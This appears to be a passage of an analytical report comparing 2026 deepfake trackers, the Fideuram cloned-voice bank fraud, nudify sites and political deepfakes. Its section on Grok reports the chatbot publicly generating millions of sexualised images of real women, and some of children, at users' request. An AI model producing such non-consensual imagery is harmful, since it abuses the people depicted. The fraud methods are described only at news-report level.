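| April | 236 | 14% | 11% | 291 | 95 |
| May | 175 | 11% | 3% | 94 | 329 |
| June | 210 | 15% | 1% | – | 233 |
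| July | – | – | – | – | 145 |
| August | – | – | – | – | 94 |

The wave of war fakes was short. Articles about the war fell from 665 in March to 174 in April and 18 in June. NewsGuard's list had reached 151 false claims by 28 August, according to Marchl and colleagues, and grew by only 18 in the next eleven weeks. EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) covers September, and none of the five most widespread false stories in it was about Iran.

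AI-made content overall declined less than the war content. EDMO's *Orbán's Fall Sends Shockwaves in Disinformation's European Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that the April fall was due to a lack of major crises and OpenAI's decision to discontinue the Sora video app. Both happened at about the same time, so the data can't separate their effects. EDMO's *Hantavirus Disinformation Rekindles Covid and Vaccines Conspiracy Theories* (2026) reports that the AI share fell again in May, to 11%, the same level as in October 2025.

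It then rose in June without Sora. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to a trend for AI-generated videos of football fans, many of them sexualised. The makers of fakes evidently had other tools and moved on to the next big event.

ImageWhisperer's figures for April also support this. Its *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) for that month shows that the number of claims about military conflict fell from 352 to 114, while the number involving AI barely changed. The drop in May is harder to interpret because the May edition's sample is less than half the size of April's, which probably reflects how the site collected its data. The share of claims involving AI, a safer comparison, fell from 34% to 25%.

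Fact-checkers are still seeing growth over a longer period. *What's the harm?* (O'Leary, 2026) describes AI-generated falsehoods as a fast-growing share of what they investigate. O'Leary works for Full Fact, which examined 112 examples with the University of Westminster.

Resemble AI's data most directly challenges the March peak, because the company also counts incidents and includes fraud and sexual imagery, which fact-checkers seldom cover. Its total rose by only 12% between February and March. Political disinformation more than doubled, from 15 incidents to 32, then fell to 16 in April, which looks like a small version of the war surge. The overall peak came in May, with 329 incidents, and the database contains no explanation for it. Limited capacity to record incidents can't easily explain the low March figure, since Resemble AI recorded more than twice as many two months later.

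None of these sources shows anything like a sevenfold jump in March, let alone a month 34 times the earlier average. The war very probably caused a real increase, but most of IdentifAI's peak seems to come from how the company collected and counted incidents. IdentifAI's figures for the spring could test this. Its count should have dropped sharply by May, as the number of war fakes did, if the war was the main cause, but stayed high if the company had become better at finding incidents.

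## How do other counts of deepfakes compare?

Resemble AI, one of IdentifAI's competitors, counted 1,567 deepfake incidents in all of 2025. IdentifAI counted about twice as many in March 2026 alone. Growth between the two periods can't explain the difference, because Resemble AI's database has only 124 incidents for March 2026, about 1/25 of IdentifAI's count.

### What each tracker counts

Resemble AI builds its count from news coverage. For 2025, it merged 3,253 reports, which the data chart website Voronoi (2026) describes as news stories, into the 1,567 incidents. For 81% of those incidents, only one outlet had covered the story. In a later report, the company reduced 1,760 news reports to 821 separate attacks. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* confirms that these cover only the first half of 2026. The company also keeps a live database, which held about 2,400 incidents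 in September 2026. The first case in it dates from March 2024, according to TechRadar.

Surfshark, which sells VPNs and other security software, counts only deepfakes connected with elections. Its researchers found 235 of them in news reports from 46 countries (Gibson, 2026, *Surge in election-related deepfakes*). The previous edition, Surfshark's *Global map* (2025), counted 38 countries, using only the latest affected election in each. That figure isn't comparable with the 235 because it counts countries rather than incidents.

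One record in the AI Incident Database can cover many pieces of media. Atherton lists the AI-generated footage from the opening phase of the Iran war as a single incident, although Thompson's New York Times investigation found more than 110 images and videos in two weeks.

Counts of deepfakes differ even within this one database. The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) gives 190 deepfake incidents from 2014 to mid-2025. The security news site Cybernews found 179 in 2025 alone, according to TechRound. Growth may explain some of the difference, but the definitions also differ. The National describes deepfakes as content that puts one person's face or voice into another's, while Cybernews included any fake audio, video or image.

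The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is the largest collection, with about 17,048 entries in September 2026, but most of them are not about deepfakes. Of 16 entries from the first half of that month, two involved synthetic people or voices. One was about a non-existent young man who advertised handbags in Spain, and the other was about a romance scam in Taiwan with more than 20,000 victims. The other 14 included a bank chief's warning about job losses and an argument about the future of Bitcoin.

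The Social Media Lab at Toronto Metropolitan University runs the Deepfakes Tracker, a research tool for searching professional fact-checks. It has no headline total, and counting its entries would not give the number of deepfakes because it also includes real footage with a false description.

| Count | Period | Unit | Sources | Total | Political share | Who runs or pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
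| IdentifAI | January 2020 to March 2026 | Deepfake incidents, merging rule unknown | English-language media and social media posts | More than 10,000 | 24.6% | IdentifAI, which sells detection |
| Resemble AI, annual report | 2025 | Unique deepfake incidents | 3,253 news reports | 1,567 | – | Resemble AI, which sells voice generation and detection |
| Resemble AI, half-year report | January to June 2026 | Separate deepfake attacks | 1,760 news reports | 821 | – | Resemble AI |
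| Resemble AI, live database | March 2024 to September 2026 | Deepfake incidents | About 4,800 news reports | About 2,400 | 19% | Resemble AI |
| Surfshark | 2020 to September 2026 | Election deepfake incidents | News media | 235 | All, by design | Surfshark, which sells security software |
| AI Incident Database | Added February to April 2026 | AI incidents of every kind | Public reports, found by editors or submitted | 109 | 15% | A non-profit that takes donations |
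| OECD monitor | Up to September 2026 | AI incidents and hazards of every kind | News articles | About 17,048 | – | The OECD, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation |
| Deepfakes Tracker | Continuing | Fact-checks | Professional fact-checkers | – | – | Toronto Metropolitan University |

The political shares differ more than they appear to. Of the 109 incidents added to the AI Incident Database, 16 were political, but the 109 include robotaxi failures and chatbot cases. The political share would be about a third if the total included only scams, political fakes and sexual images.

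The totals depend even more on the unit counted. Resemble AI's half-year report describes the same events as 821 attacks, 1,760 news reports, at least 15,736 victims and about 3.46 million files. It also gives a "potential reach" of 292.8 billion, which is the combined audience of the outlets that covered the attacks, not the number of people who saw a deepfake. Surfshark's figure of 4.2 billion people is also broad, since it is the entire population of the 46 countries.

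### Why IdentifAI's count is so much higher

Merging multiple news reports into single incidents explains only a small part of the gap between Resemble AI's count and IdentifAI's. Resemble AI had about 2.1 reports per incident, both in 2025 and in the first half of 2026. If it had counted every report separately, its 124 incidents for March would have become about 260. Even with the AI Incident Database's ratio of 4.8 reports per incident, the total would have been about 600, less than a fifth of IdentifAI's figure.

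Social media posts could easily account for the rest. Resemble AI requires a public article for every incident that people submit, whereas IdentifAI also accepted explicit mentions of synthetic media on social platforms. Suppose IdentifAI had found the same 124 events and counted each of the 260 news reports and each post as an incident. It would have needed about 2,900 posts to reach 3,165, or 23 per event, and a single viral video can attract more comments than that.

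IdentifAI probably also found real events that Resemble AI missed. Resemble AI's database has 32 incidents of political disinformation for March, far fewer than the war fakes Thompson found in half that time. Resemble AI may have grouped many of those fakes into one incident, as the AI Incident Database did. But the 313 claims involving AI that ImageWhisperer found suggest that 124 is too low for the month.

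The sources confirm two of these differences. Resemble AI merges reports about the same event, and Williams states that IdentifAI included social media mentions. The sources don't show whether IdentifAI merged duplicates, or how many of its incidents came from social media posts. But both companies rely heavily on news coverage, and it is hard to see how one could find 25 times as many newsworthy events as the other. Repeated records and social media posts are the most likely explanation for most of the gap.

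### Resemble AI's changing totals

Resemble AI's figures also conflict with one another. Its *Q2 Deepfake Detection Report* (2025) reported 487 incidents for the second quarter of 2025, up 41% from the first, which implies about 345 for the first. Its *Q3 2025 Deepfake Report* (2025) reported 2,031 for the third. These three quarters add up to about 2,860, nearly twice the 1,567 that the company later published for the whole year. That total does fit within the year's 3,253 news reports, so the quarterly figures probably counted news stories, even though the company called the 2,031 "unique incidents".

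Details in the third-quarter report support the same conclusion. It counts 15 incidents involving Barack Obama, several of which probably come from repeated coverage of one fake video of his arrest that Donald Trump shared that quarter. The breakdown by gender covers only about 130 incidents, since the 45 with female targets make up 34.6% of it.

The company also used a broad definition. Its list of major incidents includes a picture of a flooded television studio that someone made to warn about fake storm damage. It also includes a photograph of drug evidence from a police department in Westbrook, which used ChatGPT to add its logo and accidentally changed other parts of the picture.

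The live database doesn't match the annual report either. Its monthly figures allow for at most 1,092 incidents in 2025, about 30% fewer than the 1,567 in the report. For the first half of 2026, the database has more incidents than the report, 960 compared with 821. The two also sort incidents differently. The database has 52 cases of corporate fraud for those six months, while the report has 15.

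Late additions to Resemble AI's database may explain the higher figure for 2026. In July, its page showed one incident for the previous 30 days. By September, it listed 233 for June and 145 for July. The low figure for August 2026, 94 incidents, may also rise.

### Where the counts agree

Most of the counts show growth, but at very different rates. Resemble AI's live database lists about twice as many incidents for the year to September 2026 as for the year before. But the company's two reports suggest almost no growth, because 821 attacks in six months is an annual rate of 1,642, only 5% above the total for 2025. In mid-2025 the company had said deepfake attacks were doubling every six months.

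Surfshark found nine election deepfakes in 2021 and 2022 combined, and between 52 and 74 a year from 2024 onwards. The big increase therefore came before 2024. In the United States, the count rose from 28 in 2024, a presidential election year, to 34 in the first nine months of 2026.

The AI Incident Database has added entries at a nearly steady rate. Atherton reports 101 new entries for August to October 2025, 108 for November to January, and 109 for February to April 2026, when the Iran war began. This is weak evidence against a surge, because a small editorial team can process only so many cases and some of the incidents added are years old. The OECD notes that media coverage of AI incidents has grown but has fallen as a share of all AI news.

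The best evidence of growth beyond the English-language press comes from Agência Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking organisation. It analysed 1,294 fact-checks in more than ten languages and found that 81.2% of the cases of AI disinformation dated from the past two years, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Disinformation Threatens Democracies, Study Finds* (2026). Such a large share probably reflects a real increase, though fact-checkers may also have become more interested in AI over that time.

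The counts that give country figures put the United States first. Its share is 46.9% in IdentifAI's dataset and 37% in Surfshark's. The German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, tracked 133 election deepfakes in 30 countries. Its *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* has 36 for the American elections of 2024 and four for the British one. Surfshark's ratio is almost the same, with 87 American incidents and 10 British ones over a longer period. However, the United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom, so its count per person is less than twice as high in both datasets.

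Surfshark's 28 American incidents for 2024 are also fairly close to the German Marshall Fund's 36. Researchers can apparently count deepfakes with some consistency when they include only prominent election deepfakes in a single country. IdentifAI's 24.6% political share would mean roughly 2,460 incidents, more than ten times Surfshark's worldwide total. Political deepfakes include much more than election deepfakes, but the gap is another sign that IdentifAI used a much smaller unit of counting.

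Video is the most common format in IdentifAI's dataset, at 45.6%, and in Resemble AI's live database, where it makes up 39% and still images 36%. The German Marshall Fund found audio in 69% of its cases and video in 55%. It allowed several formats per case, so a fake video of a speech with a cloned voice counted as both. How prominent video appears therefore depends partly on whether a tracker assigns each case only one format.

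The counts differ on which platform has the most cases. X is first in IdentifAI's count and in both editions of Surfshark's, with about half of the cases in each. Resemble AI's third-quarter report has YouTube first with 29.9%, followed by Instagram with 26.8%, and doesn't list X.

### Shared sources

Several of these counts share data, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent counts. Cybernews took its figures on AI harms in 2025 from the AI Incident Database. Its count of 156 deepfake incidents targeting serving American officials, 90 of them involving Trump, used data from Resemble AI, according to TechRadar. MIT finds that making deepfake videos is the most common purpose of the AI systems in its tracker, which also uses the AI Incident Database's records.

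The other trackers mostly collect their own cases, but they draw on overlapping news coverage. If American newspapers write more about deepfakes, the American share rises in IdentifAI's, Resemble AI's and Surfshark's counts. The trackers' agreement about the United States could therefore partly reflect press coverage. The evidence for growth is stronger, because growth also appears in fact-checks from many countries.

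A count of deepfakes can include news about such counts. The OECD's monitor includes Ramilli's warnings, Agência Lupa's study and, in an entry titled *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), an article about the growth of deepfakes. More such entries will appear whenever a company publishes an alarming total.

The counts also can't simply be added together, because they can overlap. Resemble AI and the AI Incident Database each list a scam that used the likeness of India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman. Resemble AI's entry describes videos from September 2025 that promised 50,000 rupees a month for a deposit of 22,000. Checking whether the two records concern the same scam would require comparing the dates, the wording and preferably the videos.

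Such matching could produce more than a clean list, because the size of the overlap indicates how many incidents both trackers missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations:

**estimated total = incidents in list A × incidents in list B ÷ incidents in both**

If one list has 200 incidents, another has 100, and 40 appear in both, the estimated total is 500. The two lists together contain 260, so about 240 would be missing from both. The formula assumes that appearing in one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. Trackers that draw on the same newspapers break this assumption, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. A list from newspapers and one from police or bank records would work much better.

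Several trackers also have a commercial interest in high counts. IdentifAI and Resemble AI sell deepfake detection, and Surfshark sells security software. Resemble AI ended its third-quarter report by presenting the quarter's events as proof that it was right to move into detection, and it released its half-year report together with a new detector. This interest doesn't always lead to a higher number, though. When Resemble AI merged its reports for 2025, the total was much lower than its quarterly reports had suggested.

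### What a more careful record contains

None of these totals distinguishes a harmless joke from a fake that leads to violence. Resemble AI does rate impact in its live database, and puts 67% of the incidents there in the "low" category. Full Fact and the University of Westminster went further in assessing impact, with a grant from the UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* examines 112 items that people in the UK saw between January 2025 and March 2026. The items include false statements from chatbots as well as videos, images and audio, so not all of them are deepfakes.

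The researchers first asked whether each item would leave people with a substantially false understanding or only a narrowly inaccurate one. They put 94 items (84%) in the first group and 18 in the second. A fake photograph of a real event, for example, might be inaccurate without giving a false idea of what happened.

They then judged whether each item could plausibly cause or contribute to a specific harm, by itself or together with similar claims. 46 items (41%) had substantial potential to do so, and the other 66 had little or none. Many items were therefore seriously misleading but unlikely to cause a specific harm.

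For the harmful items, the researchers recorded the kind of harm, using eight fields:

- social unrest or vigilante violence
- abuse serious enough to affect someone's health or behaviour
- financial loss through scams and hoaxes
- damage to individual or public health
- people's dealings with the police and the courts
- attitudes to climate issues that affect policy
- belief in conspiracy theories that could lead to harm
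- social and political attitudes that influence events

They also noted that 39 of the possible outcomes could affect all or a large part of society, and 10 could affect a particular community, such as Muslims or trans people. Eight could affect individuals in no particular group, and one could affect a specific person.

Full Fact's percentages can't be used to correct IdentifAI's, because the charity selected its 112 items to illustrate different effects and does not present them as a complete or representative sample. The 41% is also based on "potential" harm, a judgement about what could happen, and is not the share of items that hurt someone.

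The method would still work on a large dataset, because people could assess a random sample of the incidents. IdentifAI could draw 400 of its 10,000 incidents and have reviewers check whether each was a separate event, whether it involved a real deepfake and what harm it could do. A sample of that size would estimate the share of incidents in each category to within about five percentage points.

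## Which deepfakes rarely reach a public count?

A random sample of IdentifAI's incidents can't include deepfakes that never entered the dataset. The dataset covers deepfakes that journalists or social media users wrote about, and they are far more likely to write about a fake president than a fake finance director. The political share of 24.6% is a share of those deepfakes, although Biometric Update presents it as part of "the total deepfake threat landscape".

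A company that loses money to a cloned voice may be the only one that knows about it, and a private person may not know that someone has turned their photograph into pornography. By contrast, when someone fakes a well-known person, many viewers recognise the face, and a press office can deny the recording within hours. In Resemble AI's *Q3 Deepfake Detection Report* (2025), 48.7% of incidents targeted celebrities and public figures, including 24 that targeted the actor Will Smith.

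The 24.6% political share would be right, however many incidents were missing, if every kind of deepfake had the same chance of entering the dataset. But suppose the dataset included half of all political deepfakes and only one in twenty of the others. IdentifAI's roughly 2,460 political incidents would then represent 4,920, its 7,540 others would represent 150,800, and the true political share would be about 3%. Those two rates are invented, but there is good evidence that sexual deepfakes and deepfake fraud against companies often go unrecorded.

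### The Fideuram fraud

In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, the chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) retells the story, first reported by the newspaper Corriere della Sera. The sender asked for urgent transfers for a deal abroad and mentioned technical problems that prevented Intesa from paying directly. The total was close to €100 million, which was not unusual for such a deal at a bank that manages €450 billion.

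A caller then claimed to be Paolo Nastasi, who runs the Italian business of the law firm A&O Shearman, and offered to act as an intermediary. Molesini knew Nastasi and thought he recognised the voice. Emails that appeared to come from the law firm gave the account details. Molesini asked the bank's finance director to proceed, and about €95 million left Fideuram, mostly for China and Hong Kong. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* dates the loss to 23–25 February.

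Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities abroad. Banks in China blocked more than €40 million, and a court order in May froze another €13 million in Portugal, according to Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026). That fits the €53 million recovery reported in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). But Reuters also reports €36 million missing, which leaves €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) puts the recovery at €59 million, which is exactly €95 million minus €36 million.

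The final loss is therefore probably between €36 million and €42 million. La Stampa's figure of €39.5 million and a €38 million charge in Fideuram's half-year accounts both fall within that range. The missing money went through a network of foreign accounts and into cryptocurrency.

The only reported use of AI was to copy the lawyer's voice. Reuters attributes this to unnamed sources familiar with the matter, and the Italian reports rely on Corriere's reconstruction. None of them mentions a surviving recording or a forensic test, so a cloned voice is likely but publicly unproven. The fraudsters could have written the WhatsApp message and the emails without AI. The voice mattered because it seemed to confirm the message independently, and people often check a suspicious request by talking on the phone to someone they know.

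The fraud happened within the period IdentifAI's report covers, but the public didn't learn of it for seven months. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons, and the bank gave no further explanation. The €38 million charge went into the accounts to 30 June under costs unrelated to ordinary business, which had been zero a year earlier, according to Zazoom's *Truffato l’ex presidente di Fideuram Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* (2026). Corriere published the story on 25 September, so IdentifAI had no public article or post to find when it published its report in April.

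The story made two more cases public. According to il Giornale, a manager at another bank had authorised transfers of about €24 million in May after a similar deception, and a smaller bank had lost about €2 million. Zazoom's *Truffa Fideuram le frodi digitali in crescita del 76%* (2026), which carries a Corriere article, identifies the first bank as Banca Ifis. Both investigations centre on cloned voices, and the banks had gone to the prosecutors themselves. Police and court files can therefore contain frauds that journalists don't know about.

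A similar scam in 2025 became public much sooner. The Star's *Italian elite targeted by scammers using AI voice impersonation* (2025) reports that fraudsters imitated the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, to ask businessmen for ransom money. The targets included Giorgio Armani and Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan. Moratti sent nearly €1 million, which the authorities later recovered. The sum was about a hundredth of Fideuram's, but the case involved a minister and several famous people, and no single company could have kept it quiet.

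### How much corporate fraud goes unreported

Resemble AI found only 15 publicly reported corporate cases in the first half of 2026, and 14 of them appeared in a single publication. It suggests, according to Tom's Guide, that businesses keep successful attacks quiet because disclosure could attract regulators, damage their reputation or worry investors.

The Fideuram case supports this explanation, but the figure of 15 is weak evidence that companies have become more secretive. Resemble AI counted 41 corporate cases in 2025, or about 20 per half-year, so the fall to 15 is modest. For the same months, Resemble AI's live database also lists more than three times as many corporate cases as its report. A low public count could also mean that few attacks succeed.

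The loss totals in these reports are more clearly incomplete. Resemble AI verified $6.95 million in direct losses from all the attacks it recorded in the first half of 2026. Fideuram's missing €36 million, about $41 million, is nearly six times as much. In the 2025 data, 71% of the corporate cases had no published loss figure, and losses in the rest totaled $74.9 million.

Even the published losses are hard to add up. Resemble AI's headline figure for 2025 is $1.28 billion, but its corporate and consumer totals add up to about $1.41 billion. One consumer case accounts for $700 million, so the yearly total depends heavily on whether that figure is right. Electe's *Deepfakes* reports a Surfshark estimate of $2.19 billion in publicly documented losses from 2019 to March 2026. Surfshark used Resemble AI's data along with two other databases, so its estimate does not independently confirm the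 2025 figure.

Other large figures do not measure losses. Resemble AI's figure of $2.24 billion for the first half of 2026 estimates the damages that companies could face in American courts for permitting or distributing the images. Lyu's article gives a figure of 8 million deepfakes for 2025, which may have begun as a forecast, since VoxBooster's *Deepfake Statistics 2026* attributes the same number to a projection that the company DeepMedia made in 2024.

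Surveys can reach companies that never publicly disclosed an attack, but most surveys measure attempts. PhilSTAR Tech (2026) reports that 41% of companies in a Ponemon Institute study had experienced deepfake attacks on executives, and that 37% of cybersecurity leaders in a Gartner study had encountered deepfakes in video calls. In a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, 74% of companies said fraudsters had targeted their executives in 2025, up from 63% in 2024. The Corriere article describes these as the same kind of fraud as Fideuram's but doesn't specify how many involved AI.

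ThreatCluster's *Deepfake Attacks Surge in 2025, Targeting Businesses via Audio and Video Manipulation* (2026) reports a survey in which 44% of businesses had received deepfake audio calls and 6% of the incidents caused significant damage. For video, the figures were 36% and 5%. If each affected business had one incident, about 2.6% of businesses suffered significant damage from a fake call and 1.8% from a fake video.

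Even so, 26 in 1,000 would mean a very large number of cases across the economy, and public trackers list only a few dozen. The respondents may have mistaken some ordinary scam calls for deepfakes, since few companies can test a voice after the call ends. But almost all of their reports would have to be wrong for the public count to be close to complete.

Official figures also suggest that public counts miss a lot of fraud. The FBI's internet crime centre logged more than 22,000 complaints in 2025 that it linked to AI, according to VoxBooster, while Resemble AI counted 330 incidents of corporate and consumer fraud worldwide that year. The gap doesn't measure under-reporting, because the FBI's figure also covers scams that use only written text, and a single incident can have thousands of victims who could each file a complaint. Even so, people clearly report many more cases to the police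 than the press covers.

In Italy, the bank workers' union Fabi used police data to calculate that losses from digital fraud had risen from €152 million to €269 million. These figures include every kind of digital fraud, not just deepfakes. The €95 million that left Fideuram would be 35% of the higher figure, so one case could explain much of such an increase in the year police recorded it.

### Three million images from Grok

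Sexual deepfakes are missing from public counts on a much larger scale. Around New Year 2026, X users were replying to women's photographs by asking Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress the women in them. Grok posted the results publicly.

The estimate of 3 million sexualised images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit organisation. According to The New York Times (2026), CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 images that Grok had produced between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. It then applied that share to all of the roughly 4.6 million images from those 11 days and estimated that 3,002,712 were sexualised, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample contained 101 sexualised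 images of children, which suggests more than 23,000 in total.

A random sample of this size is large enough for the main estimate, which has a margin of error of about 30,000 images in either direction at 95% confidence. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on 101 images, and its 95% confidence interval is about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range accounts for classification errors.

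A more serious objection to using the 3 million as a count of non-consensual imagery is that, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, CCDH did not assess whether people had agreed to the edits. The total could therefore include pictures that adults edited of themselves, and perhaps images of people who don't exist. "Sexualised" is also broader than "nude".

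The New York Times made its own estimate from 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January. One AI model picked out the images containing women, another judged whether they were sexual, and journalists checked a selection by hand. The result was 1.8 million sexualised images of women, which heise online's *Analyses* describes as a conservative estimate. It is lower than CCDH's figure partly because CCDH also counted men and children. Both analyses put the number of sexualised images in the millions, but neither shows how many people had consented.

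The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies online harms, searched X for posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Its *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports more than 428,000 such posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026, most from the end of December to 11 January. That is about a seventh of CCDH's total of 3 million images. The totals may differ because ISD's search terms missed many requests, one request produced several images, or many of CCDH's images were not edits of women's photographs.

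Even if only the 428,000 requests had produced non-consensual images, one each, there would be more than 40 for every incident in IdentifAI's dataset. Both image estimates cover only what Grok posted on X. X restricted the feature on 14 January, but Grok's separate app reportedly continued to undress real people in pictures, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Outsiders can't sample images that users make in an app and keep on their phones.

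### Nudify apps

Other tools, such as "nudify" apps and websites, exist mainly to make such images. They turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude or pornographic one. The user may show the image to nobody, or only to people who know the victim, and neither is likely to lead to a news report.

ISD found 181 websites with this function in March 2026. Together they averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month over the winter, and the largest had more than 9 million. Some sites charged as little as $1 per picture, and many gave new users one to five free attempts. Of the 163 sites accessible in the UK, two checked users' ages.

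The ten most popular sites received 161 million visits from December to February:

| How visitors reached the ten sites | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Through a search engine | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Through a link on another website | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| Through social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Through display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

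Of the social media visits, 1.82 million came from YouTube, 1.3 million from X and fewer than 4,000 from TikTok. IdentifAI, by contrast, ranked TikTok second, behind X. The platforms where people discuss deepfakes are evidently not always the ones that lead users to the tools.

Traffic is only an indirect measure of abuse. A visitor may leave without making anything, or make 50 images, and someone who uses three sites probably counts as three visitors. ISD also included general face-swapping and picture-editing tools if they lacked safeguards, so some visitors will have had harmless reasons. But it looked only at sites that ordinary search engines could find, and it considers the real market substantially larger.

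Growth is hard to judge because researchers count different sets of sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's (ISD) *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* counted almost 21 million monthly visits to 31 sites in May 2025. The later total is nearly twice as high, but it covers six times as many sites. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* tracked ten leading nudify sites and found just over 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4% in six months. ISD's top ten averaged about 54 million a month soon afterwards, probably because its list included more general tools. Indicator's 4% is the better guide to the trend because it compares the same sites over time.

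Phone apps add to the total. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports that apps identified by the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, had been downloaded 483 million times and had earned $122 million in revenue. The watchdog's search terms included "face swap", so many of those downloads may have been for ordinary entertainment.

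None of these figures is a count of victims. If the 3 million Grok images showed real people who had not consented, and each person appeared in 100 of them, that episode alone would have had 30,000 victims, nearly twice as many as Resemble AI documented for all deepfake attacks in the first half of 2026. Surveys of the general population can include victims who told nobody, but not those who don't know the images exist.

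### How the unit changes the political share

The OECD's monitor recorded ISD's whole study of 181 websites as one incident, *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse*. In a count of incidents, those websites therefore have the same weight as one fake campaign video. The monitor's automatic summary also wrongly describes the 5.7 million visits as users and attributes them all to YouTube and X, which supplied just over half.

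In Resemble AI's figures for early 2026, 137 of the 821 attacks, or 17%, involved non-consensual sexual imagery. But Grok made 87% of the files that the company could attribute to a particular tool. CCDH's estimate of 3 million sexualised images is also 87% of the company's total of 3.46 million files, so Resemble AI very probably included all of those images. If so, sexualised images made up at least 87% of the files.

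The same images would have a similar effect on IdentifAI's political share. The table below starts with 10,000 incidents, of which 2,460 are political, and adds the Grok images in different ways. This assumes IdentifAI had not already counted them individually, which is safe given its total.

| What is added to IdentifAI's 10,000 incidents | Number added | Political share |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Grok episode as one event | 1 | 24.6% |
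| One in 100 of CCDH's 3 million images | 30,000 | 6.2% |
| One in ten of them | 300,000 | 0.8% |
| The New York Times estimate in full | 1.8 million | 0.14% |
| CCDH's estimate in full | 3 million | 0.08% |

These shares are too low for a fair comparison, because the table counts sexual deepfakes by image and political ones by incident. Cyabra attributed more than 37,000 fake items to a single pro-Iranian campaign in one week. Counting those items and one in ten of the Grok images as political would raise the political share from 0.8% to about 11%, which is still less than half of IdentifAI's figure.

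Counting victims can change the result in either direction. Take four invented cases, one of them political:

| Case | Events | Files | People depicted or defrauded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake video of a minister, in five versions | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cloned voice used to rob a bank | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Investment scam using an actor's face | 1 | 4 | 68 |
| Nudified photographs of pupils at a school | 1 | 90 | 30 |
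| **Political share** | **25%** | **5%** | **1%** |

In the last column, the minister is the only victim of the political fake. If 900 voters believed the video and also count as victims, the political share rises from 1% to 90%. Any count of victims therefore depends on whether political deepfakes deceive the people who see them.

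## What do political deepfakes look like, and who makes them?

IdentifAI classified 24.6% of its incidents as "political manipulation", but the published figures don't divide that category. It could include both a forged confession and a cartoonish campaign advertisement, although only the forgery is likely to mislead voters about a candidate.

### Six kinds of political deepfake

| Kind | What it looks like | Effect on voters' knowledge, if they believe it | What a classifier could confuse it with |
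|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive impersonation | A politician appears to say or do something invented | False belief about the politician | Satire |
| Openly artificial campaign advertising | A campaign attacks an opponent with obviously AI-made scenes | Little, unless the claims in it are false | Deceptive impersonation |
| Satire | An absurd or exaggerated scene | Little, unless someone reposts it as real | Deceptive impersonation |
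| Sexual humiliation | A politician appears undressed or in a sexual pose | False belief about private conduct | Other political attacks |
| Foreign influence | Operators abroad pose as local people or media | False beliefs about events and about public opinion | Ordinary partisan posts |
| Scams | A politician appears to recommend an investment | False belief about an endorsement | Political manipulation |

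The kinds of political deepfake overlap because some refer to the content, some to the maker and some to the purpose. For example, a foreign operation can publish satire, and a scam usually contains a deceptive impersonation. A classifier that has to choose one label per incident loses information that separate fields for content, maker and purpose would keep.

Deceptive impersonation and foreign influence mislead voters the most. Sexual images mainly harm the people they depict, and scams mainly harm the people who lose money, but a classifier based on politicians' names would probably count both as political manipulation. Scams can also appear during a campaign. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams* examines advertisements, mostly on Facebook, that used deepfakes and fake news websites to defraud Canadians during the 2025 election.

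Satire and openly artificial advertising are the easiest to mistake for deception, especially if the classifier reads only an article about the video, because the article may describe any of the three simply as an AI-generated video of a politician.

### A labelled attack advertisement in Texas

In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which campaigns for Republican candidates to the US Senate, released a deepfake video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas. In it, Talarico appears to stand in front of a Texas flag, call radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat, and add, "So true. So true." The Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026) first reported the video.

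In a video that James Talarico never filmed, an AI-generated version of him recites social media posts he wrote years ago, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico* adds that he also appears to comment on the posts.

A voter who thought the advertisement's video was real would be right that Talarico had written the posts, but wrong that he had recently read them aloud and praised them on camera. The advertisement falls between openly artificial advertising and deceptive impersonation, and which it is closer to depends on its label.

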